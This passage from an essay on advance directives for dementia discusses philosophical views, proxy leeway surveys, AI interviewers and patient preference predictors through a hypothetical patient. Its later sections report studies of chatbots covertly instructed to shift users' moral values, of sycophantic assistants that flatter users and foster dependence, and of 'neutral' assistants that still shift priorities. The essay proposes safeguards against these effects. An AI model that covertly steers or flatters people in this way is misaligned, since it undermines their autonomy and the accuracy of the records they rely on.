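Some critics would distrust Ruth's contentment itself. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences. People who can't have something may stop wanting it without noticing why, like the fox in the fable that decides the grapes it can't reach must be sour. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to want what one can have, which is closer to what Ruth did when she took up gardening after arthritis ended her piano playing.

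Suppose the residence keeps its garden door locked, and after a month Ruth stops trying the handle and looks happy in the lounge. The lock may have produced this change, so her proxy shouldn't conclude that she no longer cares about gardens. On Elster's account, adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the option returns, while preferences based on experience tend to last. The proxy could have the door unlocked for a few weeks and see whether she goes out.

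Nobody can run that test for dementia, because nobody can give Ruth her memory back for a few weeks. The sour grapes objection is also weaker there. It works against people who use someone's resignation as an excuse to withhold something they could provide, but nobody is withholding Ruth's memory. Adaptive preferences are therefore a reason to keep offering her things she used to love, but a poor reason to discount her enjoyment when deciding whether to save her life.

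### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what people care about and they can't know what it will be like until they have it. Having a first child and fighting in a war are examples. Walsh (2020) argues in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that dementia is also transformative, so the preferences that emerge from it are legitimate and should carry moral weight.

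In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul agrees that dementia can be transformative. Ruth prefers no treatment before the change and treatment after it, and she has no higher-order preference that lasts through both periods and could decide between them. If she had a family, they would be looking for a fact about what she "really" wanted that doesn't exist. Paul thinks relatives shouldn't blame themselves for failing to reconcile the two preferences.

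If Paul is right, a directive loses its claim to speak for the whole person, but so do the later preferences. The argument produces a tie, and Walsh needs some further reason to favour the woman of 78. Persad adds several replies:

- Walsh's patients mostly have early or middle-stage dementia and can still make understandable requests, while Dworkin was writing about severe dementia.
- Following Agnes Callard, Persad argues that people can judge transformations by their content. Someone can want to become a parent without wanting to be transformed by dementia.
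- A few dementias are reversible, so people who have recovered could report what theirs was like.
- If directives lose their force, some people will protect themselves in other ways, for example by choosing assisted death earlier than they otherwise would.

Recovered patients may remember little, and their illness may not resemble advanced Alzheimer's. Designers of records should take the last reply most seriously. Ruth can risk the years of beans and humming if she trusts her proxy to stop when she wants it to, but she may be unwilling to if she expects it to reinterpret her wishes as soon as she smiles.

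### "I will be miserable" and "not even if I'm content"

Dworkin concedes that people are poor judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced, but he thinks this is a problem only for the view that autonomy should be respected because it protects welfare. On the integrity view, Ruth is choosing what kind of life to have led, and that choice is still hers even if she is wrong about her future moods.

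That is true of only some wishes. If Ruth refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and lonely, she never decided to give up a happy life. Enforcing her refusal when she is happy would mean acting on her mistaken prediction, not her convictions. Franklin-Hall therefore discounts value judgements that depend on incorrect predictions.

She might instead have written, "I don't want to live that way even if I'm content." Her contentment doesn't contradict this wish, since she allowed for it. Nor is the wish confused. Among the French respondents with locked-in syndrome who rated themselves happy, only half wanted resuscitation. To set her wish aside, a proxy needs an argument about which of her values have authority, such as Dresser's or Jaworska's, rather than evidence about how well people predict their feelings.

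One instruction can rest on both kinds of reason. Carter imagines that Margo has refused CPR. If her only reason was to avoid living longer with dementia, Carter would overrule the refusal because Margo is clearly happy. If she also wrote that CPR rarely works on frail people and that she didn't want to be hurt for such a small chance of success, Carter would follow it, since nothing suggests that Margo has come to like pain or risk.

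When the person left no reason, the proxy has to imagine one, and philosophers disagree about whose reasoning it should imagine. Franklin-Hall pictures the person just before the illness, watching her later self with sympathy and knowing that she will soon be in that position. Carter pictures the later woman as she is, with only the ability to reflect added. Carter's test nearly guarantees that the proxy will favor her contentment over the directive, because this woman no longer has the concerns behind the directive. Franklin-Hall's test takes those concerns into account, but the proxy must guess how much a few days of watching would have changed her mind.

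It is much easier to ask Ruth at 70, "If you turned out to be happy, would you still refuse?" She may answer too quickly if she can't picture being happy with dementia. An interviewer should describe that life concretely, including the beans and the humming, and ask again some months later.

### How strictly do people want proxies to follow their wishes?

The philosophers are arguing about what proxies owe people in general. We can also ask individuals how much leeway they want to give their proxy, and their answers vary widely.

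In 1992, the physician Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues reported interviews with 150 people on dialysis. Each person said whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway their doctor and proxy should have to override that answer if doing so would be best for them.

| Leeway | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
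| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

No default would suit most of these patients: 39 percent wanted the proxy to follow their instructions strictly, 31 percent wanted it to use its own judgement, and the rest chose something in between. On the US model form, a blank leeway box gives the proxy no leeway, so 61 percent of these patients would have had to notice the box and fill it in to get what they wanted.

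Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, asked similar questions of 337 outpatients aged 65 or over and the proxies they had chosen. Very few wanted to record specific treatments and have others follow them without exception. Among patients who wanted a directive, half preferred one with only general statements about values or goals. About 9 percent thought the proxy should have no leeway. The proxies often misunderstood how the patients wanted decisions made, and on average thought they should have less leeway than the patients wanted to give them.

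Sehgal's patients were much stricter than the outpatients, perhaps because the question was more specific. They knew dialysis well and were considering one treatment in one condition, whereas the outpatients were mostly describing a general approach. If that explains the difference, a single box for leeway on a form is too crude, because someone might give a proxy full discretion over antibiotics and none over a feeding tube.

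People still seem willing to give leeway after they have thought about it. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* describes an experiment on consent to medical research in which some participants joined an organised deliberation about the issues. Afterwards, they were generally more willing to give leeway than a comparison group, though for one type of study the effect faded within a month. Even for a risky gene-transfer study, 71 percent would still give it a month later.

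People who give a proxy leeway to depart from their recorded wishes make that decision while competent, so Dworkin's argument supports honouring it. If Ruth gives her proxy complete leeway, following her earlier wishes includes letting the proxy consider how happy she is now. Most of the conflict between Dworkin and Dresser then disappears, though it remains for people who give no leeway.

Participants in these studies were asked about leeway for relatives and doctors to depart from their instructions. A man who gives his wife that leeway is relying on 40 years of marriage, and his answer is no evidence that he would trust an AI to do the same. Ruth should state separately how much leeway she gives to a human stranger and to an AI proxy.

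The law may also give doctors leeway to depart from a directive. According to *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia*, UK doctors need not follow one if the patient has done something clearly inconsistent with it, or if there are reasonable grounds to think the patient didn't anticipate the circumstances. Dutch doctors may depart from one for "well-founded reasons". The paper cites a directive that applies when patients no longer recognise their children, though they may still be serene and smile. A doctor in either country might decline to apply that directive, or Ruth's.

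### What Ruth should write down

For each of Ruth's important wishes, her proxy needs to know the reason (including any forecast it depends on), what to do if she seems content, and how much leeway she gives. Suppose she records this in a table at age 70.

| Wish | Reason | If I seem content | Leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No life-prolonging treatment once I don't recognise my friends | I expect to be frightened and lonely | Treat me | A lot |
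| No feeding tube in advanced dementia | I don't want my life to end that way, happy or not | Still no tube | None |
| A garden I can work in | I like being needed | Keep offering it, but don't make me go out | A lot |
| Keep me properly dressed | It matters to me even if I don't notice | Still dress me, unless it upsets me badly | A little |

The first row now supports using the ventilator, although the original sentence ruled it out. A proxy reading only the left-hand column would let her die because of a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

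Ruth also needs to define "content", because otherwise her life could depend on whether someone happened to visit her on a good day. She could ask that two people who see her every week judge how content she was in the month before she fell ill. She should also distinguish seeming content from asking for something. Persad thinks that a doctor's belief that a directive is bad for the patient shouldn't be enough to override it, but that an explicit request for food, or a patient's disavowal of a do-not-resuscitate order, might justify doing so. Ruth may want her proxy to consider such requests even if she wouldn't want it to act on signs that she is content.

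### Should the record keep learning?

An AI proxy could keep collecting evidence after Ruth's decline, from carers' notes, sensors or its own conversations with her. It needs some of this evidence to follow her instructions, because it can't tell whether she is content without observing her. Using her behaviour to check a condition she set is very different from using it to revise the values she recorded.

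A learned model could blur the two without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the model halves the weight of each observation every year. When Ruth is 78, an answer she gave at 70 would have (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, of the weight of something she did that day. Even with equal weights, eight years of daily observations would outweigh 200 careful answers. The model would gradually come to represent Ruth as she is at 78. Walsh might welcome that and Dworkin would object, but whoever set the weights would have made the choice between them.

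The proxy's own decisions can also distort the evidence of what the person values. If it approves a residence with a locked garden door and Ruth stops trying the handle, a model that learns from her behaviour will infer that she has lost interest in gardens. It will then be more likely to approve the next restriction. Sedatives, boredom or a sore knee could lead it to the same inference.

Keeping two files would be safer: a record of dated entries that Ruth made or approved, and a log of how she has behaved since. A proxy following Dworkin would use the log to keep her comfortable and to check her conditions. One following Jaworska would search it for values she still holds, and one following Dresser would rely mostly on it. Separate files would at least let anyone reviewing a decision tell whether the proxy had followed the values in Ruth's record or those suggested by her later behavior.

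### Who may change it, and until when

Ruth should be able to amend her record as long as she has the capacity to make that particular amendment. Persad defends directives even on the assumption that dementia produces a new person, but accepts in a BMJ blog post that someone who remains the same person may overrule her own directive if she still has enough capacity. Carers, relatives and the company that runs the AI system should be able to add to the log but not edit the record. An AI-written summary can change a record's meaning just as an edit can, so Ruth's original words must stay available next to it.

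If Ruth loses capacity for one decision, that shouldn't freeze her whole record. Franklin-Hall's test suggests freezing each entry only when she can no longer understand what she valued and why. An interviewer could read her the entry about the feeding tube and ask why she wrote it and what someone might say against it. If at 74 she can explain her old reason and says it no longer matters to her, she has revised her wish, and the record should change. If she doesn't know what the tube is for and says "whatever you think", the entry should stay as it was, though she might still be able to change the entry about clothes.

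Dementia fluctuates, so it isn't always clear when a person has lost competence. Dworkin warns against assuming that people temporarily regain autonomy in occasional lucid periods if their wishes differ each time, because running a life requires some continuity. A reasonable safeguard would be to accept a late amendment only if Ruth requests the same change on two good days a few weeks apart, and to record both conversations.

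After the last entry is frozen, Ruth can still object to what is happening to her. Suppose she refused a feeding tube and gave her proxy no leeway, and at 78 she points to her mouth and cries for food that she can no longer swallow safely. She isn't amending her record, and it isn't clear that she is asking for a tube. Her proxy could allow small tastes by hand, despite some risk of choking, which might relieve her distress without breaking her instruction. If she made it clear that she wanted the tube, and had left no instruction about late pleas, there would be a case for trying it, because doctors can remove a tube later but can't reverse a death. Someone who would hate to be given the tube in that situation needs to say so while they still can, and to mention such pleas explicitly.

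## Can an AI interviewer draw out a person's values without shaping them?

A good record depends on someone asking Ruth awkward questions while she can still answer them, such as whether she would refuse treatment even if she turned out to be happy. Doctors seldom start these conversations, and Ruth has no family to start them. An AI interviewer could ask her at home, whenever she likes. But it could also lead her to answers she would not otherwise have given, and her proxy might never know this had happened.

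### How an AI interview works

Suppose the interviewer starts with an open question about what would worry Ruth most if her memory got much worse. She says she would hate being shut in. That could mean several things, so the interviewer asks what being shut in would be like, and she describes looking at her garden through a window that won't open. After more questions, the interviewer writes a summary, "Ruth wants to stay in her own home", and asks her to correct it. She says she would move if she could work in a garden at the new place.

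The system then tests the corrected summary by asking her whether she would go to a residence that has a garden but where staff lock the door at four o'clock in winter. If the system can't predict her answer from the summary, the summary is probably missing something.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) divided the interviewer's work among three software components. One checked whether the person had already answered a question, one reworded questions to fit earlier answers, and one wrote follow-ups. The researchers set the main questions. They randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either this system or a trained human who was not an expert interviewer. The interviews were about seeking help with their studies, and the median length was just under half an hour in both groups.

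| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviewer collected more text by asking more questions, and the number of questions depended partly on a limit the researchers set. The difference in specificity was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Students may have skipped questions because it is easier to refuse a machine, or because the follow-ups became repetitive. The model was small by current standards, so a newer one might ask better follow-ups.

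More conversation doesn't necessarily produce a more useful record. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each and then gave them 25 dilemmas. A second model predicted each person's answers no better after reading their interview than with no information about them. For 85 percent of the second model's errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which seldom showed what they would choose in a particular case.

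Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that force a trade-off and resemble the decisions the model will later be used for. Their four fixed follow-ups partly did this but didn't improve predictions, so the scenarios may need to resemble those decisions closely. That is feasible for Ruth because her illness makes some of the decisions fairly foreseeable.

### Choosing the next question

Ruth will get tired, so each question should be as informative as possible. One way to choose is by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the interviewer's uncertainty on average. *APRICOT* (2024), which describes a task-planning system that learns its user's preferences, uses this formula in a more compact form:

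expected information gain = H(before) − average H(after the answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. It is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose the interviewer thinks it equally likely that Ruth most fears dependence and that she most fears leaving home. It could ask, "How important is your independence?" or "Would you stay at home if you needed someone to wash, dress and feed you there?" These are invented estimates of how she would answer:

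| If Ruth most fears | Chance she says independence is "very important" | Chance she says she would stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 90% | 20% |
| Leaving home | 80% | 90% |

There is an 85 percent chance that she will call independence very important. That answer would raise the probability that she most fears dependence from 50 to only 53 percent, while any other answer would lower it to 33 percent. The average entropy after her answer is 0.85 × 0.998 + 0.15 × 0.918 = 0.986 bits, down from 1 bit, so the expected information gain is 0.014 bits.

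There is a 55 percent chance that she will say yes to staying at home with full-time help, which would make it 82 percent likely that she fears leaving home most. A "no" would make it 89 percent likely that she fears dependence most. The average entropy after her answer is 0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503 = 0.603 bits, so the answer provides 0.397 bits of information on average. The question about help at home is about 28 times as informative because the two fears would lead her to answer it differently.

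The calculation can't reveal a fear that isn't on the list. If Ruth most fears being shut in, she would probably choose to stay at home, which has a garden. The system would then assign an 82 percent probability to leaving being her greatest fear, and might advise against a residence with a better garden. Open questions should therefore come first. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a framework in which a model can ask open questions or invent borderline cases for the person to judge. According to Su and colleagues, however, this brought no significant gain for moral questions.

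The probabilities are another weak point. In *APRICOT*, they come from a language model pretending to be a user with each preference. If the model is wrong about how a frightened 70-year-old would answer, the system will choose the wrong questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) adds that people must be able to answer a question reliably. A question about how Ruth would feel in advanced dementia might score well but produce only a guess.

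### PreCare

For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) designed an AI system for advance care planning after watching how professionals do it. A researcher sat in on five group consultations, with 18 patients in total, at a hospital in Taiwan. A social worker there described a patient who had said nothing during a consultation and chosen every treatment. The patient's relatives were shocked, kept asking questions afterwards, and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity. The patient then changed the decision. The team took this as a reason to explore people's values thoroughly, but the patient may have given in to the family, and the account is too short to tell.

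Fourteen other people tried a conventional planning website. One had typed that quality of life mattered more than its length, and pointed out that the site wouldn't notice if they went on to choose aggressive resuscitation. Several wrote little because nothing responded to what they wrote. PreCare adds three assistants to such a site:

- An interviewer asks about values, one question at a time. It scores each reply for relevance, appropriateness and content, and a low score prompts a follow-up.
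- A question-and-answer assistant explains illnesses and treatments, using 33 prepared questions and a database that doctors checked.
- A reviewer discusses the consequences of each option before the person decides, including quality of life, cost and the demands on carers.

Twelve people gave PreCare an average usability score of 80.6 out of 100, compared with 68.2 for a typical website. Another 12, aged 26 to 73, used it with and without its assistants. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred having them. Participants thought the assistants helped them explore their values, learn more and feel more confident in their decisions.

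These results show that people liked the assistants and wrote more, but not that their records became more accurate. Confidence is particularly weak evidence of accuracy, because *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models made people more confident by agreeing with them. One PreCare user said that "encouragement and affirmation" had kept them going. Another felt bad about skipping steps because the website had replied to them, which is the opposite of what the students did. A third felt an urge to answer quickly and had less time to think.

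One participant said they would probably have accepted every treatment without the assistants. After learning that CPR fails more often than it works, they refused every one. The assistant was right to correct a mistaken belief. But the treatments on the site also included antibiotics for severe infections, and the success rate of CPR is no reason to refuse those. The participant may have had other reasons for refusing them, and a good interviewer would have asked what they were.

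### What 86.7 percent agreement means

In a study by Sim and colleagues, 15 people trained a prototype called ACPAgent on five resuscitation scenarios. Participants first made their own choice, then read ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons, and then said whether it matched what they would want. They said it did in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent), but in nine of those 65 they had just chosen the opposite.

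Only 56 of ACPAgent's recommendations (74.7 percent) matched the choice the person had made before seeing them. Giving the more popular answer in each scenario would have matched 53, although ACPAgent had no information about which answers were popular.

Agreeing with a recommendation after seeing it is weaker evidence than a blind match, because the person may accept it only because it is reasonable, because it repeats their own values back to them, or because arguing seems like too much trouble. ACPAgent was prompted to begin its recommendation with "I think you would choose", which makes disagreeing feel like correcting a claim about oneself. When the recommendation differed from their own choice, participants accepted it nearly half the time (9 of 19).

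Sim and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people reflect, and some of the nine may have improved on a hasty first answer. A study could test this by giving some participants the opposite recommendation with equally good reasons. If many of them agreed with that too, agreement would mostly reflect how persuasive the explanation was.

Participants were unsure how far to trust the AI. One complained it was "just very agreeable" and wanted it to be more critical. Another felt it had been training her instead of the other way round. She said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it, and she also wanted a human witness.

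Participants also disagreed about how much authority the agent should have. One woman, who expected doctors to attempt CPR because the law required it, preferred to trust the agent, while another participant thought decisions about life support were too painful to leave to a machine.

Participants wanted various limits on the agent, but nobody proposed a level of certainty below which it should stop and ask a human. They wanted to train it while they were lucid and before a crisis. One suggested a spending limit, such as $500,000, so that her children would not bear the cost, and another expected to be ready to die by 88. Some disliked having to answer yes or no and would have preferred to attach conditions or see a split such as 60 to 40. One woman liked the idea of an agent that would accompany her through life but worried about it continuing to learn.

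### Are the values there to find?

The discussion so far assumes that Ruth has values for an interviewer to uncover, but experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s give a reason to doubt this. Participants often chose a bet with a high chance of a modest win over one with a low chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and that the method of asking affects the result.

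*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point about ranking. People will probably order items differently when they rank a whole list than when they choose between pairs, partly because they favour items at the beginning or end of a list.

Ruth may say safety is very important when an AI interviewer asks about it, but choose her garden over a safe room when it asks her to pick one. Both answers are sincere. Her proxy should give more weight to the choice because it is closer to the decision someone will have to make, even if she had formed neither answer before being asked.

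This objection applies to some of Ruth's wishes more than others. A committed Jehovah's Witness will refuse blood however the question is put. But if Ruth has never thought about feeding tubes, the interview will help form her view. The interviewer can't avoid influencing her, so the kind of influence is what matters. She would presumably be glad to change her mind because she learned how ventilators work, but not because the interviewer praised one of her answers.

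One way to tell these apart is to compare an AI conversation with a discussion that people already accept as fair. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests whether talking to a language model changes people's policy views in the same way as a Deliberative Poll, in which members of the public discuss an issue using balanced information. Someone could organise a similar discussion about ventilation in dementia, but a group of strangers can't establish how much Ruth ought to care about her beans.

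### A neutral assistant can still change people's priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested an AI assistant instructed not to steer users. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions named no values and barred them from recommending an action. The comparison group instead read a fixed AI-written text about the considerations in the dilemma.

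People who had a conversation gave more priority to their own interests, such as personal success, relative to tradition and concern for others. Their priorities shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people considered without AI. People's opinions of the assistant did not predict how much their priorities changed.

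Participants were advising strangers, so the effect may differ when people plan their own care. If a similar shift did occur, it could affect how much a parent decides to spend on treatment rather than leave to their children. The parent would have no reason to suspect it, since the assistant hadn't recommended anything.

### Deliberate persuasion lasts longer

A company or insurer could also instruct an interviewer to steer people towards particular values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgements, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from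 7.5 to 7.0. The standardised effects in the main analysis ranged from medium to very large (d = 0.74 to 1.58). Ratings did not change after conversations with a neutral chatbot.

The changes were still there two weeks later. Participants had rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, so they seem not to have noticed that it was trying to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own, but the researchers report that this drift does not explain the result.

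Knowing someone's values may make it easier to persuade them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that presented the same facts about US defence spending in terms of either pacifism or economic conservatism. People moved in the intended direction when the framing suited their values, and in the opposite direction when it didn't. An AI interviewer that has spent an hour learning what Ruth cares about would have the information needed to choose a framing that suits her.

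### Flattery and portraits

Flattery can be easier to detect. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people readily distinguished chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic from less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). But the study deliberately made that contrast strong, and ordinary assistants may be sycophantic without being designed that way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that leading commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as a model instructed to treat those actions as justified.

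An interviewer might flatter Ruth by saying "That's a very brave way to look at it" after she says she would refuse a ventilator. She might then find it harder to admit that she is frightened of dying. An interviewer should therefore acknowledge every answer in much the same way, whichever treatment the person prefers.

The summary can influence her too. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted casually with a chatbot for several weeks and then examined an AI's portrait of their values based on those chats. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that only 63.6 percent of the AI's estimates were within one point of people's own ratings. Even so, 13 of 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, and the portrait changed how participants saw their own. If Ruth accepts a summary, it may be because it describes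 values she already held or because she adopted them after reading it.

### Safeguards

An interviewer can ask each important question twice, in different words and some time apart. The research on living wills found that a change of wording alone can change older people's choices about treatment. Asking twice should reveal which answers depend on the wording, though the research doesn't prove that it produces a better record. If Ruth refuses "being hooked up to a machine" but accepts "help with breathing for a few days", her proxy needs both answers, because an average of the two would be useless.

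Keeping Ruth's exact words guards against a misleading summary. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns researchers to treat the outputs of such interviews as AI-mediated, not as verbatim transcripts. But some of Ruth's words may have come from the AI. People in Rahman and colleagues' experiment reused words and ideas from their conversations with the AI, and one ACPAgent user was pleased that it gave her words for what she was feeling. The record should include the interviewer's questions so a proxy can see whether Ruth or the software first used the word "burden".

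After Ruth explains why she would refuse a feeding tube, the interviewer could also give her the best reasons for accepting one and ask what she thinks of them. This would expose answers she hasn't thought about, and it would address the complaint that ACPAgent was too agreeable. It isn't enough on its own, because even the assistant that recommended nothing shifted people's priorities. A persuasive model might also argue for the tube too well. It would be safer for people who disagree about feeding tubes to write the arguments in advance, and for the software to vary which side it presents first.

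Repeating the interview after a few weeks should remove brief effects like those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. It offers less protection against deliberate persuasion, whose effects lasted at least two weeks in Teng and colleagues' study. A different system, with no access to the first transcript, should therefore conduct the second interview. Guven and colleagues point out that companies can update their hosted models without announcing it, so the record should identify the model and version used for each interview.

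Evidence for having a human present is mixed. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* advises against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics, and 15 of its 66 respondents missed human interaction. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) recommends AI voice interviewers for some sensitive subjects, such as money, because people may give a human the answer that sounds respectable. Ruth could talk to the AI alone and then go through the transcript with a nurse or an independent advocate, who could notice if she was upset or confused and ask her to explain her most important answers without the screen in front of her. None of these experiments tested whether such a meeting would undo an AI's influence.

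### People with early dementia

Ruth already has early Alzheimer's disease. Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Sim and colleagues report testing their systems with people who have dementia, and one ACPAgent user noticed that none of its scenarios included dementia. Most participants in the two experiments comparing kinds of conversation, with a human or with a chatbot that had a hidden aim, were young.

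These interviews could be difficult for someone with dementia. PreCare sessions lasted 28 to 62 minutes, and some users without dementia found the process too long. An interviewer that asks its next question within three seconds may rush her when she needs time to find a word. To correct a summary, she has to remember what she meant, and if she has forgotten, she may approve it because it sounds sensible. If she gives a different answer three weeks later, she may have changed her mind, the interviewer's influence may have worn off, or she may have forgotten her reasons.

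Researchers could test the correction step by putting one false statement in each summary and counting how many people object. Participants would first consent to occasional deliberate mistakes, and researchers would correct the false statement before the session ends. They could also compare AI interviewers with human ones, and short sessions with long ones. If Ruth let "She has never liked gardening" pass, her approval of the rest of the summary would be very little evidence that it was accurate.

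## How well does a model of the person predict their choices?

Even if Ruth checks every line of her record, it may not tell her proxy what to choose, because nobody can foresee every decision. A preference predictor could estimate her choice from her own data or from the choices of people like her. Human proxies are right only about 68 percent of the time, so a predictor could make many mistakes and still be more accurate.

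### From surveys to a model of one person

The earliest design made the same prediction for everyone in the same medical situation, in effect predicting what most people would want. In 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* tested this "population-based treatment indicator", which used data on the states of health that the American public finds acceptable. The researchers took scenarios from existing studies of human proxies and counted how many patients' answers the indicator matched.

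In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would also use facts about the patient. Researchers would survey a large population about imaginary treatment decisions and look for links between respondents' answers and their demographics. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, a 2024 paper by Brian Earp and colleagues, illustrates this with a young woman in a coma. If most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue, the predictor would predict that she wouldn't either. The prediction is less reliable if she differs from those women. CareDecider, the imagined system that compares a patient with other religious users, has the same weakness.

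Critics objected that statistics about a group do not respect the individual patient. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model trained on material by or about the patient, which could include interviews, questionnaires, health records, emails and, if the patient agreed, social media. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a later reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they are still working on a detailed prototype.

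Hospitals have not adopted any of these designs. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, blame the basic idea rather than a lack of data or computing power. In their view, designers have treated predictors as automated advance directives, which supply a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. Their example is severe brain injury, where a family may have to decide within hours and a general prediction about CPR would be little help.

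### Fine-tuning and prompting

A language model can learn about a person in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. To fine-tune a model on Ruth, engineers could have it predict her letters and interview answers word by word, adjusting the weights each time it was wrong.

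In prompting, software puts Ruth's values history and some of her past choices into the text that the model reads, followed by the new question. The model's weights do not change. When the text includes a few solved examples, researchers call the method few-shot prompting.

A prompted model is easier to correct than a fine-tuned one. If Ruth changes her mind about feeding tubes, someone edits the entry, and the next prediction uses the new version. Anyone reviewing a decision can also see exactly what text the model was given. Fine-tuning on Ruth's letters changes many weights slightly, so nobody can simply look up which letter affected a prediction or delete its influence. But fine-tuning can use more material than fits in a prompt, and it can change model behavior that examples in a prompt might not.

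Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, critics of the personalised predictor, worried that a fine-tuned model might still reproduce the most common views in its original training data, which would hurt people with unusual wishes most. Earp and colleagues reply that whether this happens depends on technical choices, such as how much of the model the engineers retrain and how many times they repeat the person's data, but only testing can show whether they are right.

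If every decision can be described by the same few variables, such as age and chance of survival, researchers can also use a small statistical model instead of a language model. They can fit it using only one person's choices.

### A predictor for Swiss adults

Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor using other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people. The team trained three models to predict whether someone would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. The first used only demographic data, the second used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third added details of the person's own preferences.

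The researchers tested the models by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the models on four and predicted the answers of the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been the test group. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 percent. All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

This seems to be the first working predictor of its kind. Comparing its accuracy with that of partners from the same survey is much fairer than comparing it with the usual 68 percent. To judge what it learned, we also need to know how accurate it would be to always guess the more popular answer.

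Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analysed 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey. After weighting to represent the population, 65.2 percent wanted resuscitation. The two samples overlap but are not identical, so the baseline for the predictor is only roughly 65 percent. This formula shows how many of the mistakes made by always guessing "yes" the predictor would correct:

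share of mistakes corrected = (model's accuracy − majority guess) ÷ (100 − majority guess)

Here that is (70.6 − 65.2) ÷ (100 − 65.2) = 0.16. The best model corrected about one mistake in six, on balance.

Doing better than the partners is also less impressive than it sounds, because a partner could know something about the person and still do worse than a stranger who always said "yes". If couples' wishes were unrelated, partners who projected their own would be right only 55 percent of the time, though real couples probably agree more than that.

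The accuracy of always guessing the majority answer also varies between surveys. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* reports another study in which 80 percent wanted resuscitation. Always guessing "yes" would have scored 80 percent there, well above the predictor's 70.6. So accuracy figures from different surveys can't be ranked without each survey's baseline.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7 percent agreement for its ACPAgent, but the agent's blind predictions were right on only three more of the 75 choices than the majority guess. That is 14 percent of the 22 choices the majority guess got wrong, which is close to the Swiss result but comes from only 15 people.

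### Predicting a mistaken answer

A model can predict what someone would say about CPR without predicting what they would want if they understood it. In Switzerland, fewer than 8 percent of 70-year-olds who receive CPR outside a hospital survive to go home. Only 9.3 percent of the people in Meier and colleagues' analysis chose the correct range for the survival rate, 0 to 25 percent. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for age, health and other differences. The survey question offered no alternative such as comfort care, so some people may have said "yes" because "no" sounded like abandonment.

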